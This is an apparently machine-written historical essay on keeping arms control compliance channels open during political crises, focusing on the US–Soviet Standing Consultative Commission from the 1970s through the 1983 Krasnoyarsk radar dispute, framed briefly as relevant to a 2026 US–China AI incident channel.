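# Keeping arms control compliance channels open during political crises

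## Compliance channels and the ways a political crisis reaches them

In arms control agreements, states promise to limit the weapons they build, test or deploy. Rivals rarely trust each other to keep these promises, so many of their agreements include a compliance channel, a standing arrangement through which the parties raise and answer questions about each other's compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have usually used a consultative commission, a joint body that the agreement creates and both governments staff. Its members discuss compliance and implementation but cannot issue rulings.

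Governments that need a compliance channel also tend to quarrel about other things. Some commissions kept meeting through invasions and breakdowns in relations, while governments halted other bodies to protest matters outside those bodies' remit. This contrast bears on the AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026. An incident channel lets one government quickly warn the other about a dangerous event, and it can exist whether or not the two have an agreement to comply with.

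### Why rivals want a private place to ask

These states need a commission because of the way they check on each other. In *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain that each government watches the other's forces with its own satellites and remote sensors, known as national technical means. Later treaties added data exchanges and on-site inspections. No outside body rules on compliance, so each government decides for itself whether the other has kept the agreement. The data may stay ambiguous even after careful analysis, and the treaty text may not make clear whether a given activity is permitted. Compliance assessments are therefore "almost always a matter of judgment", and that judgment is sometimes political.

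American negotiators proposed a compliance forum in the second week of the first strategic arms talks, which opened in 1969, according to a document in the Ford Presidential Library. Soviet negotiators also saw the use of a permanent joint body, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976). The two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972. Its remit covered "possibly ambiguous" situations as well as questions of compliance, so a government could ask about something without first calling it a violation.

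According to the political scientist Carson, a state that notices something suspicious has two basic options, to disclose it or to keep it private. A commission offers a middle course, because a government can raise its question with the other party alone. Sidney Graybeal, a former US commissioner, described the advantage at a secret Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, which the committee later published as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). SALT I was the pair of 1972 accords whose compliance the commission discussed. Graybeal testified that officials could clear up an odd observation before outsiders concluded that a violation had occurred and that the agreements were "coming unglued". They could also protect their intelligence sources. For example, the United States discussed with the Soviet Union a Soviet air defence radar that it suspected had been tested in a missile defence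 role, without revealing how American intelligence had learned of it.

A public accusation is harder to take back than a private one. In Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*, Michael Krepon of the Carnegie Endowment said that during the Reagan years the Soviets usually exploited ambiguities in treaties, and critics of arms control immediately called the results violations. Once the charge is public, changing course makes the accused government look as if it is confessing, and the accuser looks weak if it drops the matter.

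Robert Buchheim, the US commissioner in 1979, conceded to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the commission's privacy conflicted with the American preference for openness. He had no complete answer for senators troubled by this, but he said the commission had worked rather well, in his opinion partly because of the privacy. He also pointed out that the executive branch told the relevant congressional committees about any specific understandings, and that governments customarily negotiate international agreements in private. Graybeal argued that private questions have to be raised early, because delay adds to suspicion and could encourage Moscow to test American will.

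A treaty commission can help resolve a dispute when both governments want a way out, as an episode from the 2000s shows. The 1991 START treaty barred the two sides from adding warheads to existing types of long-range missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared the result a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf judge that this would normally have counted as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, since it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed. Washington apparently chose not to press the point. The treaty's commission then worked out a procedure under which Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher with paint or something similar and attach a red-painted box to the front of the missile's container, so that inspectors could tell it from a Topol-M. The commission could settle the matter this way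 only because political leaders had already decided to treat it as a technical problem.

### Four layers that can freeze separately

A freeze is a halt in meetings or exchanges, whether a government announces it as a suspension, calls it a postponement or gives no explanation. Reports that arms control has "broken down" often leave unclear whether the freeze affects negotiations on new limits, the agreement itself, the commission's meetings, routine notifications or something else.

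Negotiations on new limits are the most vulnerable to a political crisis because neither side has yet taken on any obligations. In July 1968, President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would begin talks on strategic weapons. Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia the next month, and Johnson's proposed talks never took place, according to the University of Virginia Press's *Nixon and Arms Control*.

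An agreement can stall between signature and ratification, and a party can leave one that is in force. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the second strategic arms treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. State Department historians record that the Carter administration recalled it from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which had created the Standing Consultative Commission, stayed in force, however.

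A commission can also sit idle under a treaty that both governments profess to support. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States raised concerns about a Russian cruise missile in diplomatic meetings in 2013 and made the accusation public in 2014. Podvig and Woolf report that until late 2016 the treaty's own commission held no formal meeting where the two sides could exchange technical details about the missile. They think bypassing the commission for so long hindered the discussion. A crisis alone does not explain this, though relations were deteriorating in the same years and Russian leaders had become unwilling to hold substantive arms control talks with the Obama administration.

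The fourth layer consists of notifications, which are messages that an agreement requires one side to send the other on a set date or after a set event. This layer should be the most likely to survive a crisis, because notifications don't require a meeting unless the agreement ties them to one. In the 1970s the two delegations exchanged some of their required notices at the start of each commission session, and SALT II would have required them to report dismantled weapons at regular sessions at least twice a year. Under such rules, cancelling a session also stops the notices. A separate US–Soviet agreement of 1971, on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war, provided for immediate notifications instead, and a protocol that took effect in 1977 sped up their transmission.

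### Linkage

Linkage is a policy under which progress or contact on one issue depends on the other side's conduct on another. President Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, gave the idea its best-known form in the first weeks of 1969, when they were deciding whether to open the arms talks that Johnson had failed to start.

In *The President's News Conference*, Nixon (1969) rejected both holding arms talks without regard to political settlements and refusing talks until settlements came. He proposed "to steer a course between those two extremes". Eight days later, he explained his position more fully in identical letters to his secretaries of state and defence. In *Letter From President Nixon to Secretary of Defense Laird*, Nixon (1969) argued that crisis in one place and real cooperation in another could not coexist for long. He wrote that Soviet leaders should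 learn that they could not "reap the benefits of cooperation in one area" while exploiting tension elsewhere. The timing of arms talks would therefore depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Paris negotiations on Vietnam, and Nixon wanted to keep open, at least publicly, the option of no talks at all.

At a press briefing on 6 February, Kissinger said that people in the 1950s had believed political settlements had to come before arms settlements. A later school of arms controllers, to which he had belonged, treated the arms race as nearly independent of politics. Ten years of negotiation on that basis, he said, had produced some successes, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but both arms and tension had grown. He could think of hardly any dangerous incidents in the previous twenty years that the balance of arms had caused, but very many that political rivalry had caused.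 He feared that arms control separated from politics would become a "safety valve", making political conflict safer to pursue without reducing it.

Neither man would call this a precondition. Nixon told congressional leaders that month that progress on one front was not "a condition" of progress on the other. The National Security Council staff prepared talking points for his meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and Kissinger forwarded them to him in *Soviet Ambassador Dobrynin's Call on You*. One sentence in them disclaimed preconditions and then ruled out mutually beneficial arms talks while major crises festered. Dobrynin had already told the secretary of state that such a link would be unfortunate, but according to State Department historians, Soviet leaders had held up Johnson's arms control proposals by linking them to settlements in the Middle East and Vietnam.

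The case for linkage rests partly on leverage. Nixon believed that Moscow was pressing for talks, and a government can demand something in return for what the other side wants. The State Department's *Foundations of Foreign Policy, 1969-1972* describes an October 1969 meeting at which Nixon and Kissinger told Dobrynin that Soviet help towards a settlement in Vietnam might bring a dramatic American step to improve relations. A separate argument is consistency, which holds even if the leverage fails. If one set of talks continues as usual, an aggressor learns that aggression carries little penalty. Nixon also worried about the effect on his own side, telling the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that an arms agreement without political progress would create "a sort of euphoria of peace".

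Another argument concerns domestic support. A president who sends a delegation to meet an invader's officials has to defend the decision at home and, if he wants a new treaty, persuade the Senate. This argument is the least principled but may be the hardest to avoid, because even leaders who would prefer to keep talking need that support.

All of this concerned the opening of negotiations. In February 1969 there was no agreement and no commission, so applying the doctrine to a compliance channel requires a further argument. Nixon himself allowed that insulation "may well be sound" for practical matters such as scientific exchanges, but he excluded "the crucial issues of our day". A compliance commission fits neither category well, because its daily work is practical but its subject is the most dangerous weapons the two sides own. The leverage is also different. A government that refuses new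 talks withholds a possible gain, while one that boycotts a compliance meeting gives up its own chance to ask questions and comes out ahead only if the other side valued the meeting more.

### Insulation

Insulation means keeping a channel working whatever happens in the rest of the relationship. By Nixon's account, the Johnson administration had favoured it wherever Washington and Moscow saw a mutual interest. The central argument for insulation is that a channel is most valuable when relations are bad. Analysts who already expect bad faith will read an ambiguous satellite image as cheating, and they have fewer other people to ask about it. Podvig and Woolf note that formal arms negotiations were often one of the few lines of communication between the two governments during the Cold War. Weapons programmes also continue during a diplomatic protest, so unanswered questions accumulate.

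A channel may also work worst when relations are worst, which is a difficulty for this argument. Duffy and Loukiantzev found that the Standing Consultative Commission productively resolved compliance disputes except when political relations were most hostile. Podvig and Woolf reach a similar view from their own three cases, in which success depended above all on whether both governments still wanted arms control. Governments can protect the meetings from a crisis and still settle nothing in them. Even so, if a commission is still meeting, governments can take up a dispute as soon as relations improve, without first having to agree on when and where to meet.

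### How a channel stops

One side can easily stop a commission from meeting. According to the CIA memorandum, the US–Soviet commission met at least twice a year, but only on dates that both commissioners accepted, so either could stall by rejecting the proposed dates. Failure to schedule a session is less visible than a cancellation and may go unnoticed for months, which suits a government that wants to punish the other side without a public quarrel.

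A political crisis can also disrupt meetings through their location. The US–Soviet commission held all its meetings up to 1979 in Geneva, mostly alternating between the two countries' missions there. If one side stops regarding the host country as neutral, it can object to the venue while saying it wants to meet. Delegates also need visas and a way to travel, and they cannot attend if either is refused.

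Some of these halts are spillover, meaning that a crisis causes them without anyone choosing them as a protest, as when sanctions block flights or visas. Spillover can look just like a deliberate freeze from outside. A fair test is whether officials look for another way to meet, such as in a different city or by video, or let the obstacle stand.

Compliance channels can also end more formally, through legal suspension, withdrawal or expiry. A government that suspends an agreement remains a party to it but declares that it will stop carrying out some or all of its duties, which may include attending the commission. A party can also withdraw. The United States gave six months' notice under the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019, and when the treaty ended on 2 August, its commission was no longer needed. An agreement can also expire without any new decision by the parties. New START, the US–Russian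 treaty of 2010, had a final date in 2026. The American think tank NIPP (2025) quoted a commentator who called it "the last pillar of bilateral arms control". Parts of an agreement can lapse before the whole does. INF inspections ended in May 2001, and for the treaty's remaining eighteen years each side had only its own satellites and sensors to monitor compliance.

### Three questions for every case

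Cases as different as a missile commission and a naval hotline can be compared by asking whether the body met, whether it dealt with real compliance questions, and how long it took to restart.

A gap between a body's meetings is meaningful only when compared with its normal schedule. The CIA memorandum lists eight sessions of the US–Soviet commission between May 1973 and May 1976. The intervals between them ranged from under six weeks to five months, even though there was no political freeze. A four-month gap after an invasion would therefore not be evidence that the crisis had disrupted that commission, but a year-long gap would.

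Attendance can also make a channel look better protected from a crisis than it is. The commission's second session opened eleven days before the October 1973 war in the Middle East and closed about three weeks after the fighting stopped, but the delegates' first priority then was to write procedures for dismantling old weapons. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the useful exchanges on compliance began later, at a special session that the United States requested. Agreeing on forms and reading out prepared statements do not count as addressing a real compliance question, which arises when one government challenges something the other has done and the answer could be that the other broke the agreement.

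The length of a restart is best measured from the date the next session would ordinarily have opened, because a crisis that begins between sessions interrupts nothing at first. Recording when substantive work resumed also helps, since the two dates can be far apart. The INF commission finally took up the Russian missile in late 2016, but by Podvig and Woolf's account, the United States did not identify it as the 9M729 until late 2017.

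## The US–Soviet commission after the invasion of Afghanistan, 1980

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan began on 24 December 1979, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan* (1980). By 4 January President Carter had recalled his ambassador from Moscow, asked the Senate to put off SALT II and restricted grain sales. His officials were cancelling or postponing meetings on subjects ranging from farming to air travel. Yet the Standing Consultative Commission met later in 1980. How the two governments had designed the commission, and how tightly they controlled it, may partly explain why.

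### What the founding documents provided

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty gave the commission seven tasks. Its members were to consider compliance questions and ambiguous situations, receive information that either side volunteered, discuss any unintended interference with either side's satellites and sensors, and agree on procedures for dismantling missile defences. The other three tasks were to consider changes in the strategic situation that affected the treaty, proposals to amend it, and "further measures aimed at limiting strategic arms". These were so broad that, on paper, the commissioners could have discussed almost anything to do with strategic weapons.

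The memorandum of 21 December 1972 set up the commission that this article called for. Each government would appoint a commissioner, a deputy and whatever staff it thought necessary. The commission had to hold two sessions a year, but either commissioner could call an extra one on reasonable notice, and the two sides could agree to meet outside Geneva. The memorandum also put the commission in charge of the 1971 agreement on accidental nuclear war and the Interim Agreement, the half of SALT I that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed these texts with its 1979 hearing.

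The privacy rule is paragraph 8 of the commission's regulations, which the two commissioners signed on 30 May 1973. It required private proceedings and allowed the commission to publish them only if both commissioners expressly agreed. In December 1972, while the regulations were being drafted, a Soviet negotiator offered to accept paragraph 8 if the Americans dropped the label marking the document as a joint draft. Graybeal, soon to be the first regular US commissioner, refused. He told the Soviet side that his instructions left him no latitude, according to the U.S. SALT Delegation's *Standing Consultative Commission* (1972).

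Graybeal later testified that the negotiators had made clear that the rule did not let either commissioner veto a government's decision to publish. In July 1979 the State Department published an account of the compliance questions each side had raised. One of the Soviet questions was about the privacy of the proceedings.

### How a session worked

The first eight sessions lasted between two and a half and eleven weeks, judging by the dates in the CIA memorandum. The delegates met in formal plenaries, in smaller meetings of the commissioners with their deputies and secretaries, and in working groups for drafting. They told the press when a session opened and closed, and gave the date and place of each meeting, but generally nothing else.

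Both delegations included military officers. The Soviet commissioners of the 1970s were generals, with civilian deputies. The American commissioners were civilians, with a general or an admiral as deputy. A senior intelligence officer also sat on the US delegation to advise it on protecting sources.

Neither commissioner had the authority to decide what to raise. In Washington, an interagency working group studied the intelligence and set out the options, and the president decided whether to put a question to the Soviet side. Buchheim told senators that neither he nor his colleagues on the commission made those decisions. According to Everard's thesis, *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation*, the procedure in Moscow was similar. Soviet delegates reported the American arguments to an interagency group, which decided by consensus and sent back replies for them to deliver. The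 delegates could not discuss anything outside their written directives. Everard therefore describes the commission, on the Soviet side, as a channel for communication more than for negotiation.

During a political crisis, a delegate who can speak only from approved text is unlikely to turn a technical meeting into an argument about an invasion. But such a delegate also can't improvise a compromise, so the meeting's usefulness depends on the delegate's instructions.

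Buchheim testified that the delegates spent the overwhelming majority of their time on carrying out the agreements, for example by working out how to dismantle a launcher, and little on compliance questions. When they did discuss compliance, the Soviet side insisted on roughly equal numbers of complaints about each country. In 1975 it asked about 177 American launchers for the Atlas and Titan I missiles, all of which the United States had taken out of service by the end of 1966. Graybeal thought the Soviets already knew what had happened to the launchers and asked partly to keep the number of complaints even.

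The concern for balance extended to the seating arrangements. The two missions took turns hosting meetings, and the guest normally spoke first. Graybeal once asked the Soviets to host twice in a row because the usual American room was unavailable. By his account, which Everard quotes, they immediately suspected that he was trying to raise something before they could speak.

### The launch-control silos

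In one of the commission's best-documented cases, the United States determined in 1973 that the Soviet Union was building extra silos, of a different design, at a number of its missile sites. The Interim Agreement barred both sides from starting to build additional fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, so the silos violated it if they were for missiles. Graybeal ranked this issue second in importance among the eight compliance issues that Washington raised.

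The Soviet side replied that the silos were hardened launch-control facilities, protected posts from which crews would fire missiles in other silos. The agreement did not limit such facilities. American officials continued the discussions through 1975 and 1976 while intelligence agencies gathered more information, and they came to believe that the silos did serve a launch-control function. In early 1977, after another review of the intelligence and without a finding from the commission, Washington closed the matter but kept watching for activity that might justify reopening it.

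Everard puts the first American query in June 1973, during the commission's first session, but Graybeal, who led the US delegation at the time, wrote that the commission first took up compliance issues at the special session of early 1975. The 1973 query may therefore have gone through another channel, perhaps the one between Kissinger and Dobrynin, which Graybeal mentions elsewhere in his testimony. If so, the commission's part in the case lasted about two years rather than four.

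Critics of SALT saw the episode as a failure. Senator Gordon Humphrey, whom Everard quotes, complained that the silos had first appeared in 1970 but Washington had not asked about them until mid-1973, and had finally resolved the question by "accepting the Soviet position". Everard answers that the United States had detected the silos by 1972 but had mistakenly counted them as missile silos. He says the construction of more silos in early 1973 prompted the query, which followed within three to six months.

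Humphrey had a point about speed, because years passed before Washington was satisfied. If the silos had been for missiles, the Soviet Union could have finished them in that time. The charge that Washington was too trusting is weaker, since according to the State Department, the decision rested on new intelligence as well as the Soviet explanation. However, outsiders can't check that intelligence because the published account does not describe it. Privacy helped the two governments discuss the silos, but it also made it hard for the American side to show sceptics that it had not simply given in.

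### What Carter cut and what he left alone

The National Security Council (1980) had SALT on its agenda when it met on the afternoon of 2 January. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* (1980) lists twenty-six decisions from the meeting. Under the first, officials would leave SALT II on the Senate calendar without seeking a vote. They would say publicly that SALT was important whatever the tone of relations with Moscow, but that this was the wrong time to vote on it. On 3 January, Carter asked the Senate majority leader for a delay, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

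Many of the other decisions reduced contact. Carter recalled Ambassador Thomas Watson and suspended preparations for new consulates in Kiev and New York. His officials cancelled meetings of the joint committees on agriculture and health, and postponed talks on trade and civil aviation. They would review any other meeting at the level of assistant secretary or above and presume it cancelled unless there were overriding reasons to hold it.

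In an address on 4 January, Carter announced restrictions on grain, fishing and strategic technology. The Olympic boycott came later. On 2 January the council had agreed only to say it would assess whether the United States should attend the Moscow games. President Profiles' *Jimmy Carter Afghanistan* also lists a return to draft registration and a sizable military buildup among his responses.

Arms control was less affected. If asked, officials were to say that the other bilateral negotiations should proceed. Talks on a nuclear test ban would continue slowly, and the government would pursue those on chemical and radiological weapons "since they are in our interest". It postponed a meeting of the heads of delegation to the talks on conventional arms, due the following week. Carter therefore applied linkage selectively, penalizing the Soviet Union mainly through trade, prestige and official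 contact while most arms control work continued without much publicity.

Brzezinski's list does not mention the Standing Consultative Commission. The general line on arms control may have covered it, although that line was about negotiations and the commission dealt mostly with agreements already in force. The presumption against senior meetings could also have applied, since an ambassador led the US delegation. The commission's location in Geneva also helped keep the channel open. Washington planned to delay or refuse some visas for official visits to the United States and limited the Soviet airline Aeroflot to two scheduled flights a week, but neither step stopped Soviet delegates from travelling to Switzerland.

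SALT II was much more exposed to the crisis than the commission was, because ratification required two-thirds of the Senate after a public debate in which any speaker could bring up Afghanistan. The commission could meet if the two governments simply sent their delegations. Carter could also delay the treaty vote without breaking an obligation to Moscow, whereas refusing to meet would have violated the memorandum's requirement of two sessions a year.

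Shelving the treaty nevertheless affected the commission's work. In their first session of 1979, the delegates had started drafting procedures for dismantling weapons above the SALT II limits, but these would apply only once the treaty was in force. International law still required both signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat the unratified treaty's purpose, but this gave the commissioners no dismantling to supervise.

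### The 1980 sessions

A memo of 9 March 1981 in the Reagan Library's *SALT (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks)* folder is direct evidence that the commission met in the autumn of 1980, some nine to twelve months after the invasion. In it, Alexander Haig, the new secretary of state, told President Reagan that the next session "was tentatively scheduled at last fall's session" to begin on 25 March.

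The evidence for a spring 1980 session is indirect. Everard counts 28 regular sessions between 1973 and 1986, excluding special sessions and treaty reviews. That averages two a year for fourteen years, so if 1980 was missing a session, another year must have had an extra one. Haig also described the commission as meeting at least twice a year and did not suggest that it had recently failed to.

The invasion probably did not interrupt a session. The sixteenth session had opened on 21 August 1979 and would have ended in November even if it had lasted as long as the longest of the early sessions. The next regular session would normally have opened in the spring. Both commissioners stayed in their posts after the invasion. Everard lists Buchheim as US commissioner until 1981 and General Viktor Starodubov as his Soviet counterpart from March 1979 to 1986.

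The exact dates and business of the 1980 sessions are unknown, since neither Haig nor Everard gives them. Brzezinski's list records no debate about whether to send the delegation. The delegates presumably exchanged their usual notices about dismantled weapons, because the procedures they had agreed in 1974 required it. It is uncertain whether either side pressed a serious compliance question. The evidence therefore shows that the commission kept meeting through the crisis, but not that it resolved anything.

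Secrecy accounts for some of this uncertainty. In the early 1990s, Everard reported that the texts of the commission's agreed statements were still classified, as were the records of how the delegates had reached them. The government has since opened some of the early files, including the CIA's 386-page *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), which contains minutes of a June 1974 meeting.

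In American documents of the period, "SCC" can mean either the Standing Consultative Commission or the Special Coordination Committee, a White House body whose working group prepared the commission's instructions. The State Department index to its documents on Carter's Soviet policy lists "SCC meetings" on the Olympic boycott, Afghanistan and Cuba. These were all meetings of the White House committee, so they are not evidence that the commission met.

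### Why the commission kept meeting

One likely reason is that both governments still wanted the limits they already had. Later in 1980, the US secretary of state stressed to Dobrynin that Carter was determined not to abandon the ratification of SALT II or the objectives of arms control, according to a record of their conversation in the National Security Archive. A Soviet text of 1 February 1980 in the Digital Archive (1980) listed the withdrawal of SALT II from consideration among grievances against Washington, which suggests that Moscow wanted the treaty too.

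The Soviet record in the commission also suggests that Moscow cared about the agreements, since it volunteered an embarrassing violation. Under the 1974 procedures, the Soviet Union had four months to dismantle an old launcher once the submarine replacing it began sea trials. In early 1976 it missed the deadline for 41 launchers. The Soviet side admitted this before the Americans could raise it, and agreed to send no more submarines with replacement missiles on sea trials until it had caught up. Graybeal called the missed deadline the only violation he knew of. Howard Stoertz, a senior intelligence officer at the 1979 hearing, judged that the admission had been difficult for Moscow and must have had approval from the top.

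Both governments wanted the limits, but they could have observed the agreements for a year without sending anyone to Geneva. Without the meetings, Washington would have lost the Soviet dismantling notices and its regular chance to ask about them. The delegates also set a provisional date for the next session before they went home, so the meetings would continue unless someone decided to stop them.

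The commission's obscurity may have made it easier not to take that decision. *SCC*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described the commission as "little known, poorly understood", and Buchheim called it a "silent service". Sending a delegation to Geneva produced no handshake for the newspapers to cover. Staying away would have been a weak protest because, unlike an Olympic boycott, few people would have noticed it.

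The senators and officials most likely to object to a session in 1980, however, knew that the commission existed. In September 1979 the columnist Jack Anderson had accused the Soviet Union of cheating on its submarine missile limits and the State Department of accepting its excuses. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, had made similar charges in Reader's Digest. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee released its hearing on the subject in November, less than two months before the invasion. The commission's obscurity can therefore explain the lack of public outcry over its meetings, but not why officials in Washington were content to hold them.

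In a joint appraisal of the commission, Buchheim and the political scientist Dan Caldwell stressed a different reason. According to Everard, they thought its success depended partly on staying out of matters "outside its field of assigned responsibilities", and they blamed its problems on the policymakers above it. Buchheim had run the American side for several years and was hardly a neutral judge, but the commission did work this way. Everard notes that the Soviet government in particular wanted to keep it to technical details.

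This restraint was a choice, since Article XIII let the delegates discuss changes in the strategic situation and new limits on weapons. Gloria Duffy, quoted by Everard, observed that the two governments had used only a small part of this mandate. Because delegates followed written instructions, the governments could keep Afghanistan off the agenda by leaving it out of those instructions. Graybeal wanted the same discipline within the commission's work, and told the senators that it was a mistake to make settling one compliance issue depend on settling another.

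By staying within its remit, the commission avoided a bitter dispute but left a very serious compliance question to officials who were already arguing about Afghanistan. In 1980 Washington suspected that an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk pointed to a breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which was not among the agreements assigned to the commission. The State Department index shows that Brzezinski and other senior officials dealt with the matter instead.

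The commission's narrow remit probably helped the delegates work together, but it is less convincing as the reason their governments sent them. In his memo, Haig proposed postponing the March 1981 session, even though the commission was no better known than before and its remit had not changed. The new administration in Washington, he wrote, wanted time to consider whether to keep observing the 1972 agreements. Of the three explanations, the wish to keep the existing limits therefore fits the evidence best.

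## The same commission under Reagan, 1981–1988

The Standing Consultative Commission kept meeting through some of the worst years of US–Soviet relations, but for much of that time it settled very little. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had already narrowed its agenda. At the spring session of 1980, according to Everard in *Arms Control Discourse*, the delegates stopped work on procedures for SALT II, the treaty that Carter had shelved. The next disruption came in January 1981, when Ronald Reagan took office with advisers who disagreed about whether to keep the existing limits.

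### A session held nine weeks late

In a memo of 9 March 1981, Haig proposed postponing the session from 25 March to 27 May. He wanted time to decide about the 1972 agreements and a fresh review of Soviet compliance. He saw no sense in attending the administration's first formal SALT meeting with the Soviets "without a well-considered position". He planned to offer Moscow the new date when he told them of the delay, and to say publicly that the delay had no policy significance.

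Some of the strongest objections came from people who distrusted SALT. In a memo of 10 March in the Reagan Library file, Robert Schweitzer and Sven Kraemer of the National Security Council staff listed the objectors as the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, senior Pentagon civilians at the level of Fred Iklé and Richard Perle, and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger. But Haig told Reagan that Weinberger was comfortable with the delay.

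Schweitzer and Kraemer warned that cancelling a meeting while asking Congress for a much larger defence budget would give Moscow a propaganda victory. They wanted the delegates to use the session to read out two statements of two or three sentences each, one on Soviet compliance and the other on Soviet conduct in Afghanistan, El Salvador and perhaps Poland, and to propose a special session three or four months later. Their plan would have brought the commission into political quarrels that its delegates normally left to others. Haig's nine-week delay may have protected the commission's remit.

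Richard Allen, the national security adviser, gave Reagan the arguments against postponement on 17 March, when some delegates were already gathering in Geneva. He still "regrettably" recommended the delay, after the columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak had reported that the administration was divided. Reagan agreed, and the commission met on 27 May.

The United States had chosen this freeze for its own convenience and set a date for ending it. Even so, the new administration gave the commission little support. An admiral was acting US commissioner in March, and a brigadier general had taken over as acting commissioner by the time the White House drafted a reply to a senator's letter of 12 May. Everard reports that Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, suggested replacing the usual written statement of American compliance measures with a spoken one.

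Washington made its wider complaints through its embassy in Moscow. On 5 June the American chargé d'affaires raised the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, reports of chemical weapons in Afghanistan and Soviet nuclear tests with Georgy Korniyenko, the first deputy foreign minister. A State Department cable described these as additional to the SALT issues "being addressed in the SCC". Korniyenko denied all the allegations on 22 June. The embassy got no better answers than the commission, although it was not bound by the commission's narrow remit or privacy rule.

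### Deadlock and a treaty review, 1982

In October 1981 the American delegates raised concerns about where the Soviet Union was placing its large radars. The Soviet delegates replied only that the locations reflected "technical and practical considerations". At the September 1982 session, the Americans accused the Soviet Union of secretly deploying the SS-16, a long-range missile, at Plesetsk in northern Russia. The Soviet side said that it had not deployed the missile and was not producing it, and that no clause of SALT II applied to it. Everard records that the delegates deadlocked and went into recess.

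The American evidence was thin. Everard cites the political scientist Gloria Duffy, who noted that US satellites had reportedly never detected an SS-16 at Plesetsk. In late 1985, American intelligence saw crews loading support equipment for mobile missiles onto rail cars there, and many analysts concluded that the missiles, if there had been any, were going into storage.

Soon after the deadlock, the two governments used the commission for the review that the ABM Treaty required every five years. According to the communiqué of the Standing Consultative Commission (1982), a specially convened session conducted the review from 9 November to 15 December, and each side reaffirmed its commitment to the treaty's aims and to consultation through the commission. The communiqué mentions no dispute. It is good evidence that both governments wanted to be seen supporting the treaty, but not that the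 delegates had settled any questions about it.

### The airliner and the walkout, 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The commission still held its autumn round in Geneva that month. The American delegates used it to make two serious accusations, one about a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia and the other about tests of a new missile.

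The negotiations on new limits soon collapsed. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Arms control chronology*, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles on 23 November. The strategic arms talks held their last session on 8 December, and the Soviets set no date to resume. A week later the talks on conventional forces in Europe also adjourned without setting a date to resume, although the participants agreed in January to return in March.

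Everard writes that the commission continued to function despite these strains, with each side raising narrow technical issues. It is unclear whether the delegates were still in Geneva on the day of the November walkout, but the session numbers suggest that they kept to their schedule afterwards. The sixteenth session opened in August 1979, and a special session in July 1986 was the thirty-first. Two regular sessions a year, plus the 1982 treaty review and the special session, bring the count to exactly thirty-one. Everard's numbers for 1981 and 1982 are one lower, which would allow for an additional session but would not imply a missed one.

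The Soviet negotiators left the missile talks as NATO began deploying new American missiles in Europe, the same weapons the talks covered. The commission had no responsibility for those missiles, and the agreements it did deal with remained in effect. By leaving the commission too, Moscow would have lost a place to complain about American conduct without putting any pressure on NATO to stop the deployments.

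### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty restricted large radars because they take years to build. A government planning a nationwide missile defence would have to start building them early, so the other side could spot a radar in a forbidden place in time to respond. Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across some 4,600 kilometres of Soviet land.

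CIA analysts found a new Soviet radar in satellite images in mid-July 1983. By 27 July, Evans and Novak had published a column in the New York Post headed "New Soviet Radar Violates SALT Pact", which Hamm cites in *Soviet SALT Cheating*. The accusation was public before the commission had discussed the radar. Washington asked for a special session on it, but Moscow refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Soviets Open Special SALT Meeting*. Discussion of the radar had to wait until the regular round in September.

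At the commission, the American delegates declared the radar a violation and called on the Soviet Union to dismantle it. They argued that it looked like other Soviet early-warning radars and that its likely frequency was unsuited to tracking satellites. The Soviet delegates replied that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and neither side changed its position.

Reagan included the radar in his 1984 and 1985 reports to Congress on Soviet non-compliance. When new arms talks opened in Geneva in March 1985, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov told reporters that somebody was "making a fuss about nothing" and that any questions belonged in the commission (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. and Soviets Open New Geneva Arms Negotiations*). His government had by then been giving the same unhelpful answer there for a year and a half. A British minister told Parliament that the commission's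 proceedings were confidential, but that Washington had raised the radar "on various occasions" without getting a satisfactory answer (Hansard, 1986).

The Soviet explanation was false, but the worst American suspicion, that the radar was meant to guide interceptor missiles, was probably wrong too. Everard cites a former Soviet general, Boris Surikov, who said that planners had first chosen Norilsk, much further north. Building on the permafrost there would have cost about a billion rubles, against roughly 350 million at the site they used. An American team that visited the radar found mortared blocks and windows, with no shielding against the effects of a nuclear explosion. The team estimated that the radar operated at about 180 megahertz, a frequency poorly suited to guiding interceptors. The Arms Control Association, an American pro-arms-control group, concluded in 1987 that the Soviet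 Union had chosen the illegal site mainly to get early warning cheaply.

Everard argues that the radar was only a potential violation, because it never became operational and the treaty does not define "deploy". This reading would defeat the purpose of the rule, because a government that could object only once a radar was working would lose the years of warning the rule was supposed to provide.

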